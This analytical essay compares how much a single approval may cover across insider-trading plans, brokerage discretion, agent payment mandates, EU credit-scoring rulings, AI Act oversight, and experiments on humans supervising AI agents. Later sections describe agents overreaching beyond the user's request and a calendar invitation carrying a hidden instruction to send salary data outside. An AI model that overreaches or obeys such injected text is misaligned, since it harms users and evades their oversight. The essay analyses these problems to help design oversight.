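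Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### When adopting a plan is the decision

One US rule relies on old approvals by design, although an approval's age is normally a weakness. Executives often own shares in their company and may want to sell some, for instance to pay for a house. They also regularly learn things that other investors don't know, and trading while aware of important nonpublic information is illegal. If every sale needed a fresh decision, some executives could hardly ever sell.

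Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in 2000, moves the trading decision to an earlier date. An executive can adopt a written trading plan while unaware of any material nonpublic information. The plan must specify the amount, price and date of the trades, provide a formula for them, or leave the executive no later influence over them. Someone else may then lawfully carry out the trades even if the executive has since learned important news, because their legality depends on what the executive knew when adopting the plan.

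This works only if the executive stops deciding, but before 2023 an executive could adopt several plans and cancel some of them later. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and an executive adopts one plan to sell 10,000 shares in March and another to sell 10,000 in June. In February she learns that the company is about to lose its largest customer, which will probably push the price down to $40. She cancels the June plan and keeps the March one, receiving $500,000 instead of $400,000. If the news had been good, she would have cancelled the March plan. She adopted both plans innocently but chose between them with inside information. The ban on insider trading doesn't directly cover cancelling a plan, because cancelling is neither a purchase nor a sale.

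Other insiders traded almost as soon as they adopted a plan. The old rule had no waiting period, so they could make a first trade the same day. The SEC's release *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) cites several studies that found suspicious patterns. David Larcker and colleagues examined sales under such plans between January 2016 and May 2020. Sales within 30 days of adoption were about 50% larger than sales six or more months later. Plans that started trading before the next earnings announcement also tended to avoid large losses. Other researchers found signs that insiders cancelled planned sales before good news.

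These patterns don't prove that any particular executive cheated, because people may plan a large sale quickly for innocent reasons. But the SEC acknowledged that outsiders can seldom tell what someone knew on the day they adopted a plan, so it added conditions that are easier to check.

### The 2022 changes

Directors and senior officers must now wait before the first trade under a plan. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Final Amendments to Rule 10b5-1 and Related Disclosure Requirements*, the wait ends 90 days after they adopt the plan or two business days after the company publishes its results for the period in which they adopted it, whichever is later, but it can't exceed 120 days. An officer who adopts a plan on 1 February, at a company that publishes its first-quarter results on 5 May, could start trading on about 7 May. By then most of what the officer knew in February about that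 quarter should be public.

A&O Shearman's *SEC changes requirements for Rule 10b5-1 plans* lists the other main changes. Employees and others who aren't directors or officers must wait 30 days before trading, but companies buying their own shares don't have to wait. Directors and officers must state in the plan that they aren't aware of important nonpublic information and are acting in good faith. The rule also limits overlapping plans and allows only one single-trade plan in any 12 months.

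The rules limit single-trade plans because a plan with one sale is hardly different from an ordinary decision to sell. If executives could adopt one whenever they liked, they could get the plan's legal protection while still deciding trade by trade. By contrast, a plan to sell 2,000 shares every month for two years covers 24 sales, and an executive can't know in advance which of them will benefit from inside information.

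According to JD Supra, if an insider changes the amount, price or timing of the trades in a plan, the law now treats this as cancelling the old plan and adopting a new one. The earlier approval ends and a new waiting period begins. This is a clear renewal condition, and it is more useful than a fixed expiry date because it applies when new information may have influenced the insider.

An insider with one plan who learns good news can still cancel the plan outright and keep the shares. The insider then has to wait again before trading under a new plan, and the company must disclose each quarter which directors and officers adopted or ended plans. These measures make repeated cancellation slower and more visible, but an insider who cancels only once may still gain from it.

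### AI agents at brokerage firms

An AI agent that trades can be much less predictable than an execution algorithm, and nobody has to write down its strategy beforehand. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report, stated that existing rules apply to such tools as they do to any other technology. It warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority", and suggested that firms consider where to place human review. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, created no new requirements but listed trade execution agents among the types that firms were beginning to explore.

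FINRA's latest guidance, its 2027 oversight report published on 7 December 2026, is more specific and more cautious. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested practices include keeping detailed logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and denying agents access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. A firm that followed this last suggestion wouldn't need to decide whether a person should approve each of an agent's trades, because the agent couldn't make any.

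Rule 3260, the older rule on discretion, would be awkward to apply to an agent that did trade for clients. It requires the client to authorize "a stated individual or individuals", which most naturally means people. A firm could name a human broker who uses the agent, but the broker might then exercise discretion in name only. The rule also requires a supervisor to promptly approve each order, which would be hard to do in any serious way if the agent placed 500 orders a day.

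Some customers already let their own agents trade. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood (2026) began allowing customers to connect an outside AI agent to a separate account. The agent can use only the money the customer puts into that account, and the customer is notified of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a later product page, adds that customers review each trade beforehand unless they turn this setting off. According to the page, agents will soon be able to research and trade continuously, which would make approving every trade much more tiresome.

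The technology news site The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. That is few compared with Robinhood's 27.7 million customers, and most people were using the accounts to experiment. Some set agents against each other or used them only for research.

Robinhood lets the customer choose whether to authorize each trade or the funded account as a whole, but its arrangement doesn't include the independent supervisor who watches a human broker's discretionary account. Robinhood says that it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and that customers are responsible for reviewing the activity. The market access rule still applies to Robinhood as a broker, but it covers erroneous orders and financial exposure, not whether a customer's agent trades too often.

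A limit on funds doesn't solve that problem. Suppose an agent has $5,000 and buys and sells the full amount once a day for 250 trading days, losing 0.05% each day to the gap between buying and selling prices. It would lose almost 12% of the money in a year even if its trades otherwise broke even. Robinhood charges no commission on shares, but trading firms and exchanges pay it for customers' orders, so it can earn more when agents trade more. The same conflict of interest led regulators to review whole accounts.

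### Mandates for an agent's purchases

Payment systems for AI agents also separate general permission from approval of a particular purchase. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with support from more than 60 other organisations. The standard lets shops, banks and card companies check what a person has authorized an agent to buy. In the original version, the user gives this authorization through digitally signed records called mandates.

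If the user is present, the agent finds a product and the user signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. If the user will be away, they can sign an intent mandate beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit, and the agent may buy a product once the conditions are met. A third record, the payment mandate, shows the bank and card network that an agent is involved and whether the user was present.

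These choices closely resemble a client's choices with a broker. A cart mandate is like consent to one trade, and a broad intent mandate is like discretionary authority. Robinhood describes a customer who tells an agent to buy a particular pair of trainers in their size when the price drops below $300. That is close to a broker's discretion over time and price, because the customer has fixed the item and the quantity. For a retail investor, such permission would normally end the same day, but a shopper might reasonably leave it open for a month, since a bad purchase of trainers costs far less than one of shares.

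A signed mandate is good evidence of what the user agreed to, which helps if the user later disputes a payment. It is weaker evidence that the agent understood the request. An intent mandate for "comfortable running shoes under $150" leaves the agent to decide which shoes are comfortable, and the signature remains valid even if the agent chooses badly.

Mandates can also add up, like the contract agent's renewals. Ten intent mandates of up to $300 each authorize as much as $3,000. Robinhood's agent credit card addresses this with a spending limit on a separate virtual card, and customers can also choose to approve every purchase. Approvals can stop a bad purchase, but once customers stop reading the requests, only the spending limit still protects them.

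## The three laws compared, and what AI rules count as a decision

The laws on attacks, medical consent and trading authority all limit how much one approval can cover, but they differ in whom they protect. In medicine and finance, the person who gives the approval is usually the one harmed if it goes wrong, whereas in war it is usually someone else.

| | Attack | Medical consent | Trading authority |
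|---|---|---|---|
| Usual unit | One attack, though states disagree about its size | One procedure or course of treatment | One trade, or all trades in an account |
| Who decides | The commander or planner | The patient | The client, or a broker with the client's written permission |
| Who the law protects | Civilians | The patient | The client |
| What someone may approve in advance | Strikes that the commander can foresee will be lawful | Named procedures, including extra ones that may become necessary | Trades that the broker will choose |
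| What ends the approval | Signs that the target isn't military or that civilian harm would be excessive | Withdrawal, or a significant change in the patient's condition or the risks | Withdrawal, or the end of the day for permission over time and price |
| How the parts add up | Military advantage counts over the whole attack, but each target needs its own check | A further procedure usually needs its own consent unless it is urgent | A supervisor reviews the account's total trading and costs |
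| Remedy | Mainly prosecution, or claims between states | Damages for battery or negligence | Compensation for the client, and fines or bans for the broker |

### When the approver bears the risk

A patient who agrees to six cycles of chemotherapy suffers the side effects and can stop after the third. A client who lets a broker choose trades can lose money but can withdraw permission at any time. Both know best how much a bad result would matter to them, so it is reasonable to let them save time by approving many treatments or trades at once.

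People who live near a target never agreed to the attack and can't call it off. If one approval covers ten strikes instead of one, the commander saves time while the civilians bear the extra risk. Convenience is therefore a poor reason for a commander to treat a day of firing as a single attack, even though it is a good reason for a client to grant discretionary authority.

Consent makes authority given in advance easier to justify, but it doesn't prevent errors from a badly chosen unit of decision. A client can agree to 60 trades, each sensible on its own, and still lose a quarter of the account to costs.

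Even in medicine and finance, one person's consent isn't enough when someone else bears the risk. A patient can agree to receive a kidney, but surgeons need separate consent from the sibling who donates it. A client can accept heavy losses but can't waive the broker's automatic limits on orders, because those limits also protect the rest of the market.

### Purchases and harm to outsiders

An AI agent can put either its user or an outsider at risk. If a shopping agent buys shoes that don't fit, the user who authorized it loses the money. Trading authority is the better model for such purchases. The user can reasonably either approve each one or give the agent standing authority with a budget, provided they can revoke that authority at any time.

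If a landlord's agent sends an eviction notice to the wrong tenant, the landlord authorized the agent but the tenant bears the harm. The law on attacks is closer to this case, because the landlord must take care on behalf of someone who had no part in the decision.

One action can affect both the user and someone else. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a dinner for six, and the agent emails the restaurant a $60 deposit and mentions that one guest is pregnant and can't eat soft cheese. The user can accept the risk of losing the deposit, but can't agree to the disclosure on behalf of a friend who hasn't told anyone yet. The user could therefore give the agent standing authority to pay restaurant deposits up to $100, but still require a checkpoint before it passes on another person's health information. Sorting by task would miss this difference, because both effects come from the same booking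 and even the same email.

### Where the comparisons break down

A client who signs a form giving a broker discretion also has other protections. The broker has passed exams, owes the client legal duties and can lose the right to work in the industry, and an independent supervisor reviews the account. The user of a shopping agent has little of this protection. Trading losses are also financial, so a court can order someone to repay them, whereas an agent with access to a user's computer can delete the only copies of family photographs. The comparison with trading therefore supports a large unit of decision only for losses that the user has capped and could recover from.

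Medical consent fits agents badly for different reasons. Courts let surgeons treat some unexpected conditions because a patient under anaesthetic can't answer questions. An agent's user can usually answer a message within hours, so an agent has a weaker excuse for not asking. Medical consent can also be limited to a part of the body, such as one ear, while a request to "sort out my inbox" has no physical boundary.

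The law on attacks would be too permissive for companies in one respect. It lets a commander carry out an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians, provided the expected deaths aren't excessive compared with the military advantage. A company may not harm outsiders just because doing so would save it a lot of money. The law would be too strict in another respect. Most harm that agents do to outsiders is small and repairable, such as an invoice sent to the wrong customer. If companies had to show in advance that every possible outcome would be lawful, as the ICRC expects of commanders, they would have to give up many harmless uses of agents.

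Accident law is a better guide to these smaller harms. A delivery firm doesn't ask every pedestrian for consent, but its drivers must take care and the firm pays for injuries. The law on attacks offers a narrower lesson: an outsider's protection shouldn't depend on the user's consent, and harm that is hard to repair calls for a judgment beforehand.

### A credit score can be the decision

A loan applicant is partly an outsider to the system that scores her, because she asks for the loan but doesn't choose the system and can't switch it off. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives her a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects her. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with her explicit consent. To apply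 the article, a court must first work out which step in a credit check is the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

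The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculated result that largely determines what happens next.

They also gave a practical reason. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score. The lender, which had bought the score, would have to explain it without knowing how SCHUFA calculated it. The applicant could ask both companies and still not get an explanation.

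The ruling moves the protection from the bank's refusal to the agency's earlier calculation of the score. SCHUFA's reading would let a bank describe its decisions as human by having an employee sign every refusal at the end of the process. Under the court's reading, that signature comes too late to change the score's legal status. Scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and even then the applicant must have at least the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

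### The case for the narrower reading

SCHUFA's position has some merit. A score affects no one until a lender uses it, and the same score can have different effects at different banks. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a certain score, while another looks at their income and savings and refuses 55. The score would almost certainly be a decision at the first bank but might not be at the second. SCHUFA's legal duties would then depend on what its customers do after they buy the score, which it may not know.

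A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the score's status as a decision was less clear than the other conditions of Article 22, and that the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. A high rate of agreement with the score is also ambiguous, since a bank might refuse 97 of 100 applicants after reviewing each file carefully and finding the score nearly always right.

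The court still had the better argument, because the applicant needs an explanation whichever company issues the refusal. But a lender could add a second factor that changes few results and then claim that it no longer draws strongly on the score. A regulator would have to compare outcomes with and without that factor to check the claim.

### After SCHUFA

The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception, so the ruling didn't settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of a score but not its calculation. The legislature had thus protected people at a later step than the one the CJEU now counts as the decision.

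In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

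The law may change again, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal concerns when automated decisions are lawful and wouldn't directly reverse the court's view of what a decision is. In July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the proposed GDPR changes were still in a separate legislative process from the EU AI Act amendments.

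### The AI Act's different units

The AI Act mostly classifies whole systems by their intended purpose. A system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for a use on a fixed list, which includes hiring, credit scoring and some police work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop it.

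Article 14 doesn't fix how many outputs one human judgment may cover. The number depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. If a system ranks 400 job applicants, a recruiter might review every application, check the ranking as a whole or look at a weekly sample. The weekly sample would be hard to defend, because under Article 14 the overseer should be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and the recruiter can't override a rejection they never see.

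For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, Article 14(5) does fix the unit as one match, however many faces the system scanned to find it. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" greatly affects how many errors get through. Suppose a system produces five false matches a day, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of them. One reviewer would let through a false match every two days on average, and two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would let through one every 20 days. If the second reviewer just follows the first, the rate returns to one every two days, even though the log contains two approvals.

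The rule has a large exception. National or EU law can remove the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The exception could therefore remove the protection in some of the settings where a false match can do the most damage.

Article 26(10) adds another unit of decision for police who search recorded footage for a suspect. A judge or comparable authority must generally authorize each use, beforehand or within 48 hours, although the initial identification of a potential suspect is exempt in some cases. The judge considers whether the search is justified, and the two reviewers under Article 14(5) consider whether the match is correct. Neither review replaces the other, because an unjustified search can still produce a correct match.

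### Does dividing a system avoid the rules?

A system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk label under Article 6(3) if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepares for a later assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

This could reward splitting a decision into smaller tasks. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications. One program turns them into a table, a second removes duplicates and a third sorts them by type of qualification. Each could plausibly count as a narrow procedural task. If an agent then combines the results and passes only 30 applicants to a manager, the system has in effect rejected the other 370.

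The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, even if some would be exempt alone. The guidelines apply the same principle to agents that work through linked actions. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed results into the assessment of an individual case.

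The draft isn't entirely consistent about agents. One passage limits the rule to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose. Another could be read to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system. The first passage makes more sense, because a program that removes duplicate files doesn't become dangerous just because an agent runs it.

Other examples in the draft show where the Commission limits the exemption. As in SCHUFA, a program's influence on the result matters more than who signs the decision. In a visa office, a program may file documents under fixed headings such as "travel itinerary", but it loses the exemption if it labels evidence "useful" or "less useful". A program may show a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, but recommending how to decide the case doesn't count as preparatory work.

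The Commission also says that a provider can't declare a system low-risk just because it has added a human approval step. Human involvement can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but it doesn't change what the system is for.

Enforcement is weaker than these principles suggest because providers assess their own systems. They must document an exemption and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can investigate and fine them for misclassifying it to avoid the rules. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but the Parliament and the member states kept it, according to Paul, Weiss. Without the register, authorities would find it much harder to discover that a provider had split one hiring system into three exempt products.

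Responsibility is also less clear if three vendors each sell one component and the employer connects them. A business that adapts a general-purpose model for a listed use may itself become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The Commission has planned separate guidelines on how responsibility is shared in such cases.

### Later dates and unfinished guidance

Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so for now a rejected borrower has stronger rights under the GDPR.

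The Commission's classification guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that authorities will use them as a benchmark. They explain which systems need human oversight but don't cover how many actions one person may approve at a time.

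### Where guidance puts the checkpoints

Official and expert guidance on agents is more specific about when a person should decide. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer, more complex chains of tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at defined intervention points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

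South (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, because one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. In one example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds. Asking the analyst about each change would either stop the work or produce hundreds of careless approvals.

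South describes three alternatives. A person can set a policy that limits spending, data and speed, and software enforces it. They can approve an aim in ordinary language, such as booking travel for a conference, which the system translates into specific permissions. Or software can let routine actions through and ask the person about unusual ones. The second option relies heavily on the translation, because a user who approves "book my travel" may never see that the system has translated it into permission to share a passport number with five websites.

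Singapore's 2026 IMDA framework for agents is voluntary guidance. It calls on organisations to define their checkpoints and gives four kinds of trigger: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user sets. For the agent that renews 40 software contracts, these might be a contract above $100,000, a signature, a price that has doubled, and any dealings with a vendor the company is suing.

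These triggers would catch many bad actions but could miss small ones that add up. The agent could add a $2,000 option to each of the 40 contracts without setting off any trigger based on size or unusual behaviour, and the company would spend an extra $80,000. The spending policy that South describes would catch this if the limit applied to the whole quarter. South also suggests credentials that expire after a fixed number of uses, so an agent can do only a known amount before someone renews its permission, even if revoking it takes effect slowly.

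The Singapore Consensus describes several working designs. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before consequential actions, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. LangChain's software lets a reviewer edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. This makes it easier to object, because a manager who notices an order for 500 licences can change it to 50 without making the agent start over.

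Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions into chunks that people can undo as one unit. This works best if the checkpoint comes at the end of a chunk. If an approval covers ten actions but the system can undo only the whole chunk of 25, a reviewer who rejects the ten must also undo the other 15.

The consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. As with Utah's 250 prescription reviews, it is hard to decide what an agent's record proves about it. An agent that has handled 500 refunds of $20 without a mistake may still mishandle a refund of $5,000, or fail to notice one customer claiming 50 small ones.

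### Is consent at the start enough?

Surapani and colleagues argue that approving an agent's task once isn't enough for a high-risk system under Article 14, because people must be able to intervene in the system and interrupt it. For an agent, they think this requires permission that a person can revoke during the work and a control that can block an individual request. They write that a consent screen shown only before the work begins "satisfies neither".

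Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday and allows up to $1,500. The agent finds a ticket for $847. If the user cancels the trip while the agent is still searching, the permission to pay should end too, even though the price is within the limit and the credential hasn't expired. They found no standard mechanism that ties a payment permission to the task in this way, so an approval that was valid when the user gave it can be out of date within minutes.

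The argument shows that consent alone isn't enough, because Article 14 is about oversight while a system is in use. But it doesn't show that a person must approve anything after the start. A user who consents once, can see what the agent is doing and has a working stop button could arguably meet the requirement. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that the Act prescribes results such as oversight and traceability, not a technical design. The Act's oversight duties also apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that books flights normally isn't one.

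Their own design involves a person mainly when something goes wrong. In one case, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and an invitation contains a hidden instruction to send salary information to an outside address. Software blocks the request because the user had allowed the agent only to read the calendar. The user can then confirm the block, allow the action once or narrow the agent's permission. The user answers one question with a clear context instead of a long series of requests to read calendar entries.

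The design is weakest against harm that builds up across permitted actions. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. Limiting how much information an agent gathers over a whole task was the only requirement that no family met more than partially. An agent allowed to read a colleague's calendar, travel bookings and expense claims could infer from them together that the colleague is attending job interviews. A reviewer approving one request at a time would have no reason to refuse any of the three.

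### Approval before release

Some proposals, including a joint statement by the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers of 16 November 2026, put the human decision at the largest unit, the deployment. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the advisers want stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

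Members of the US Congress have proposed that the government review advanced models themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

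The case for such a review is that outsiders may bear risks they haven't consented to. If a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients would bear much of the risk, and no company could ask all of them for consent. A public regulator can decide on their behalf and, like the executives who approve an agent's launch, can refuse before anyone depends on the model.

But one approval would then cover everything those users do. A regulator might accept a model because most of its uses are beneficial, even though the company could have removed one dangerous capability and released the rest. An approval given in March could also be out of date by June if the company lets the model make payments or run for days without supervision, so the regulator would need renewal conditions for such changes. The regulator also couldn't learn from reviewing the model whether a particular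 landlord's agent was about to evict the wrong tenant.

The SAFE AI Act would deal with some of those cases after the fact by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The tenant would still receive the notice, but might be able to claim against the developer without having agreed to anything. Liability would also give the developer a reason to build in a checkpoint, which the landlord might not have asked for because working without one saves time.

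## Experiments on approving actions, plans and standing rules

A developer who adds a human checkpoint must also choose whether the person there will approve one action, a plan, or a rule for later actions. Experiments can show how well people judge each of these. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists found that people may choose differently when they face two decisions separately than when they face them as one.

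### Two gambles or one

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to imagine facing two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of the students chose both the sure gain and the gamble on the loss.

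Together, those two choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Someone who gambled on the gain and accepted the sure loss would have a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair is $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 students the two combined gambles, all 86 chose the better one.

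The 150 students were told to look at both choices before answering, but they still judged each one alone. A group playing for real money did much the same. An employee who approves 40 contracts over three months is even less likely to consider them together. The unanimous result probably overstates the benefit of combining decisions, though, because one of the combined gambles was better in every outcome, and real choices are rarely that clear.

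Combining decisions can also make people accept more risk. In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but would have taken 100 such bets in a row. The colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer bets, which has a less than 1 in 2,000 chance of happening. A reviewer might therefore refuse all 100 bets when judging them separately but accept them all when judging the series.

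### One patient or many

Medical decisions don't follow this pattern reliably. In 1990, Redelmeier and Tversky gave doctors and students hypothetical cases that described either one patient or a group of similar patients, and they often answered the two versions differently. In one case, students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment for one woman with a blood condition than for many such women, although the treatment helped on average. Samuelson's colleague, by contrast, found a risk more attractive when it was repeated.

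Later researchers mostly failed to find the difference. DeKay and colleagues repeated the blood-condition case in 2000 with enough participants to detect an effect of the original size, but did not find one. In a later experiment, 69 doctors and medical students and 99 undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of giving none, either for one patient or for 1,000. Giving none ranked about 8.4 out of ten for one patient and 8.2 for 1,000, which is not a significant difference. Yet 73% of the undergraduates who answered a follow-up question expected the number of patients to matter.

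One explanation is that people readily let a $200 win offset a $100 loss, but hesitate to let ten extra years for one patient offset two lost years for another. In support of this, DeKay and Kim found in 2005 that participants considered it less appropriate to add up results across patients than across bets. If this explanation is right, reviewers may be more likely to average results when one company bears all the gains and losses than when particular people are harmed.

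### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Ting Yan applied the question to AI agents in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software each supervised an agent through the same simulated day, which took about 11 minutes. The agent sorted out an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans in 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, and the other seven went beyond it (overreach). These included reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and announcing the trip publicly.

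Some participants approved or denied every action. Others had help from an AI model, which let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The rest wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

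| | Approval of every action | Automated review, then a person | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests each person answered | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower under standing rules than under approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The share under standing rules was also 14.5 points lower than under automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

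Most participants with standing rules still decided on each action separately, so this result is weaker evidence for small units than it seems. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only sends each action back to the person when it comes up. The other 26 rules settled the decision in advance, 16 with "never" and 10 with "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

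The weak protection therefore came mainly from how people answered the requests. If they had approved 40.3% of the requests, as the participants who saw every action did, they would have let through about 80 instead of 133. Together with the "never" rules, that lower approval rate would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than requiring approval for every action did.

Yan's data can't explain why people with rules approved requests so often. Perhaps someone who has just written a rule takes a request as a sign that the protection is working. Also, only people who had chosen "ask" received requests, and they may have been more lenient than those who chose "never". But this difference can't account for the lower overall protection, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

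A "never" rule for reading private information would have blocked both actions in that category, which were overreach, without stopping any necessary work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Their caution is understandable, since they didn't know which requests would come up and might have needed an exception. But in 56 cases where participants had answered "never" to a similar example before the day began and then faced the action under an "ask" rule, they approved it 24 times.

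The groups were small, and Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the original random assignment. Without them, that group shrinks to 16 people, but its gap with the group asked to approve each action grows to 25.0 points. Overreach also isn't always harmful. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. The gap doesn't depend on that call. Excluding it, these 34 people approved 32% of the overreach requests, compared with 61% among people with standing rules.

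### One dangerous command

Human reviewers did much worse in a larger test by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one routine permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did not run it.

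Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Auto mode, a software feature that checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue may not be the only cause. Testers who reached their 50th request before the dangerous one appeared may have worked fast and clicked quickly from the start.

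The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, so both seem to have found some of the same commands hard to catch.

Anthropic published the test to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it depends on which commands the company chose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so useless software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocks.

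### Why the two results seem to clash

People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of overreach in Yan's experiment, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Automated review did slightly worse than people in one experiment and far better in the other.

Automated review was good at spotting overreach in both experiments, but the results reversed because only auto mode could block commands itself. In Yan's experiment, the model picked out all seven overreach actions but could only refer them to a participant, who often approved them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

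Several differences could explain why the people performed so differently:

- Overreach made up seven of the 18 requests in Yan's experiment, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among routine ones.
- Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", whereas the testers had to recognise danger in a technical command.
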